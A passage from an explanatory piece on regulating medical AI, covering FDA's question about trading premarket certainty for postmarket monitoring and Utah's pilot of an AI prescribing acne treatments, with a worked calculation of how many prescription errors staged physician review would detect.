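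FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after a device goes on sale. Monitoring lowers the adoption threshold most when clinicians can detect mistakes quickly. It would do little for a cancer program whose missed cases are discovered years later. The paper does not change any rules. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

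Utah is already trying a staged approach. On 5 October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The state already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and a physician supervises it less closely as the number of patients grows.

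To see how much each stage could reveal, suppose that one prescription in 100 is wrong, that each patient receives one, and that the physician recognises every mistake:

| Patients | What the physician does | Chance of seeing at least one wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it | 63% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 98% |
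| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The first stage protects patients but could easily miss a fault of this size. The second would probably reveal it, though rarer faults could go undetected in both. If the physician found no serious mistakes in the first 500 prescriptions, the true rate of such mistakes could still plausibly be as high as one in 170 (3 divided by 500).

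That may be an acceptable risk for acne creams, because the possible harm is small and a patient who reacts badly can usually stop the treatment. But 500 reviews would be far too few for a system that prescribed digitalis, where a wrong dose can kill. The reviews also show only whether a physician agrees with the prescriptions. To find out whether patients do as well with the system as with a doctor, Utah would have to follow patients treated each way and compare their skin.
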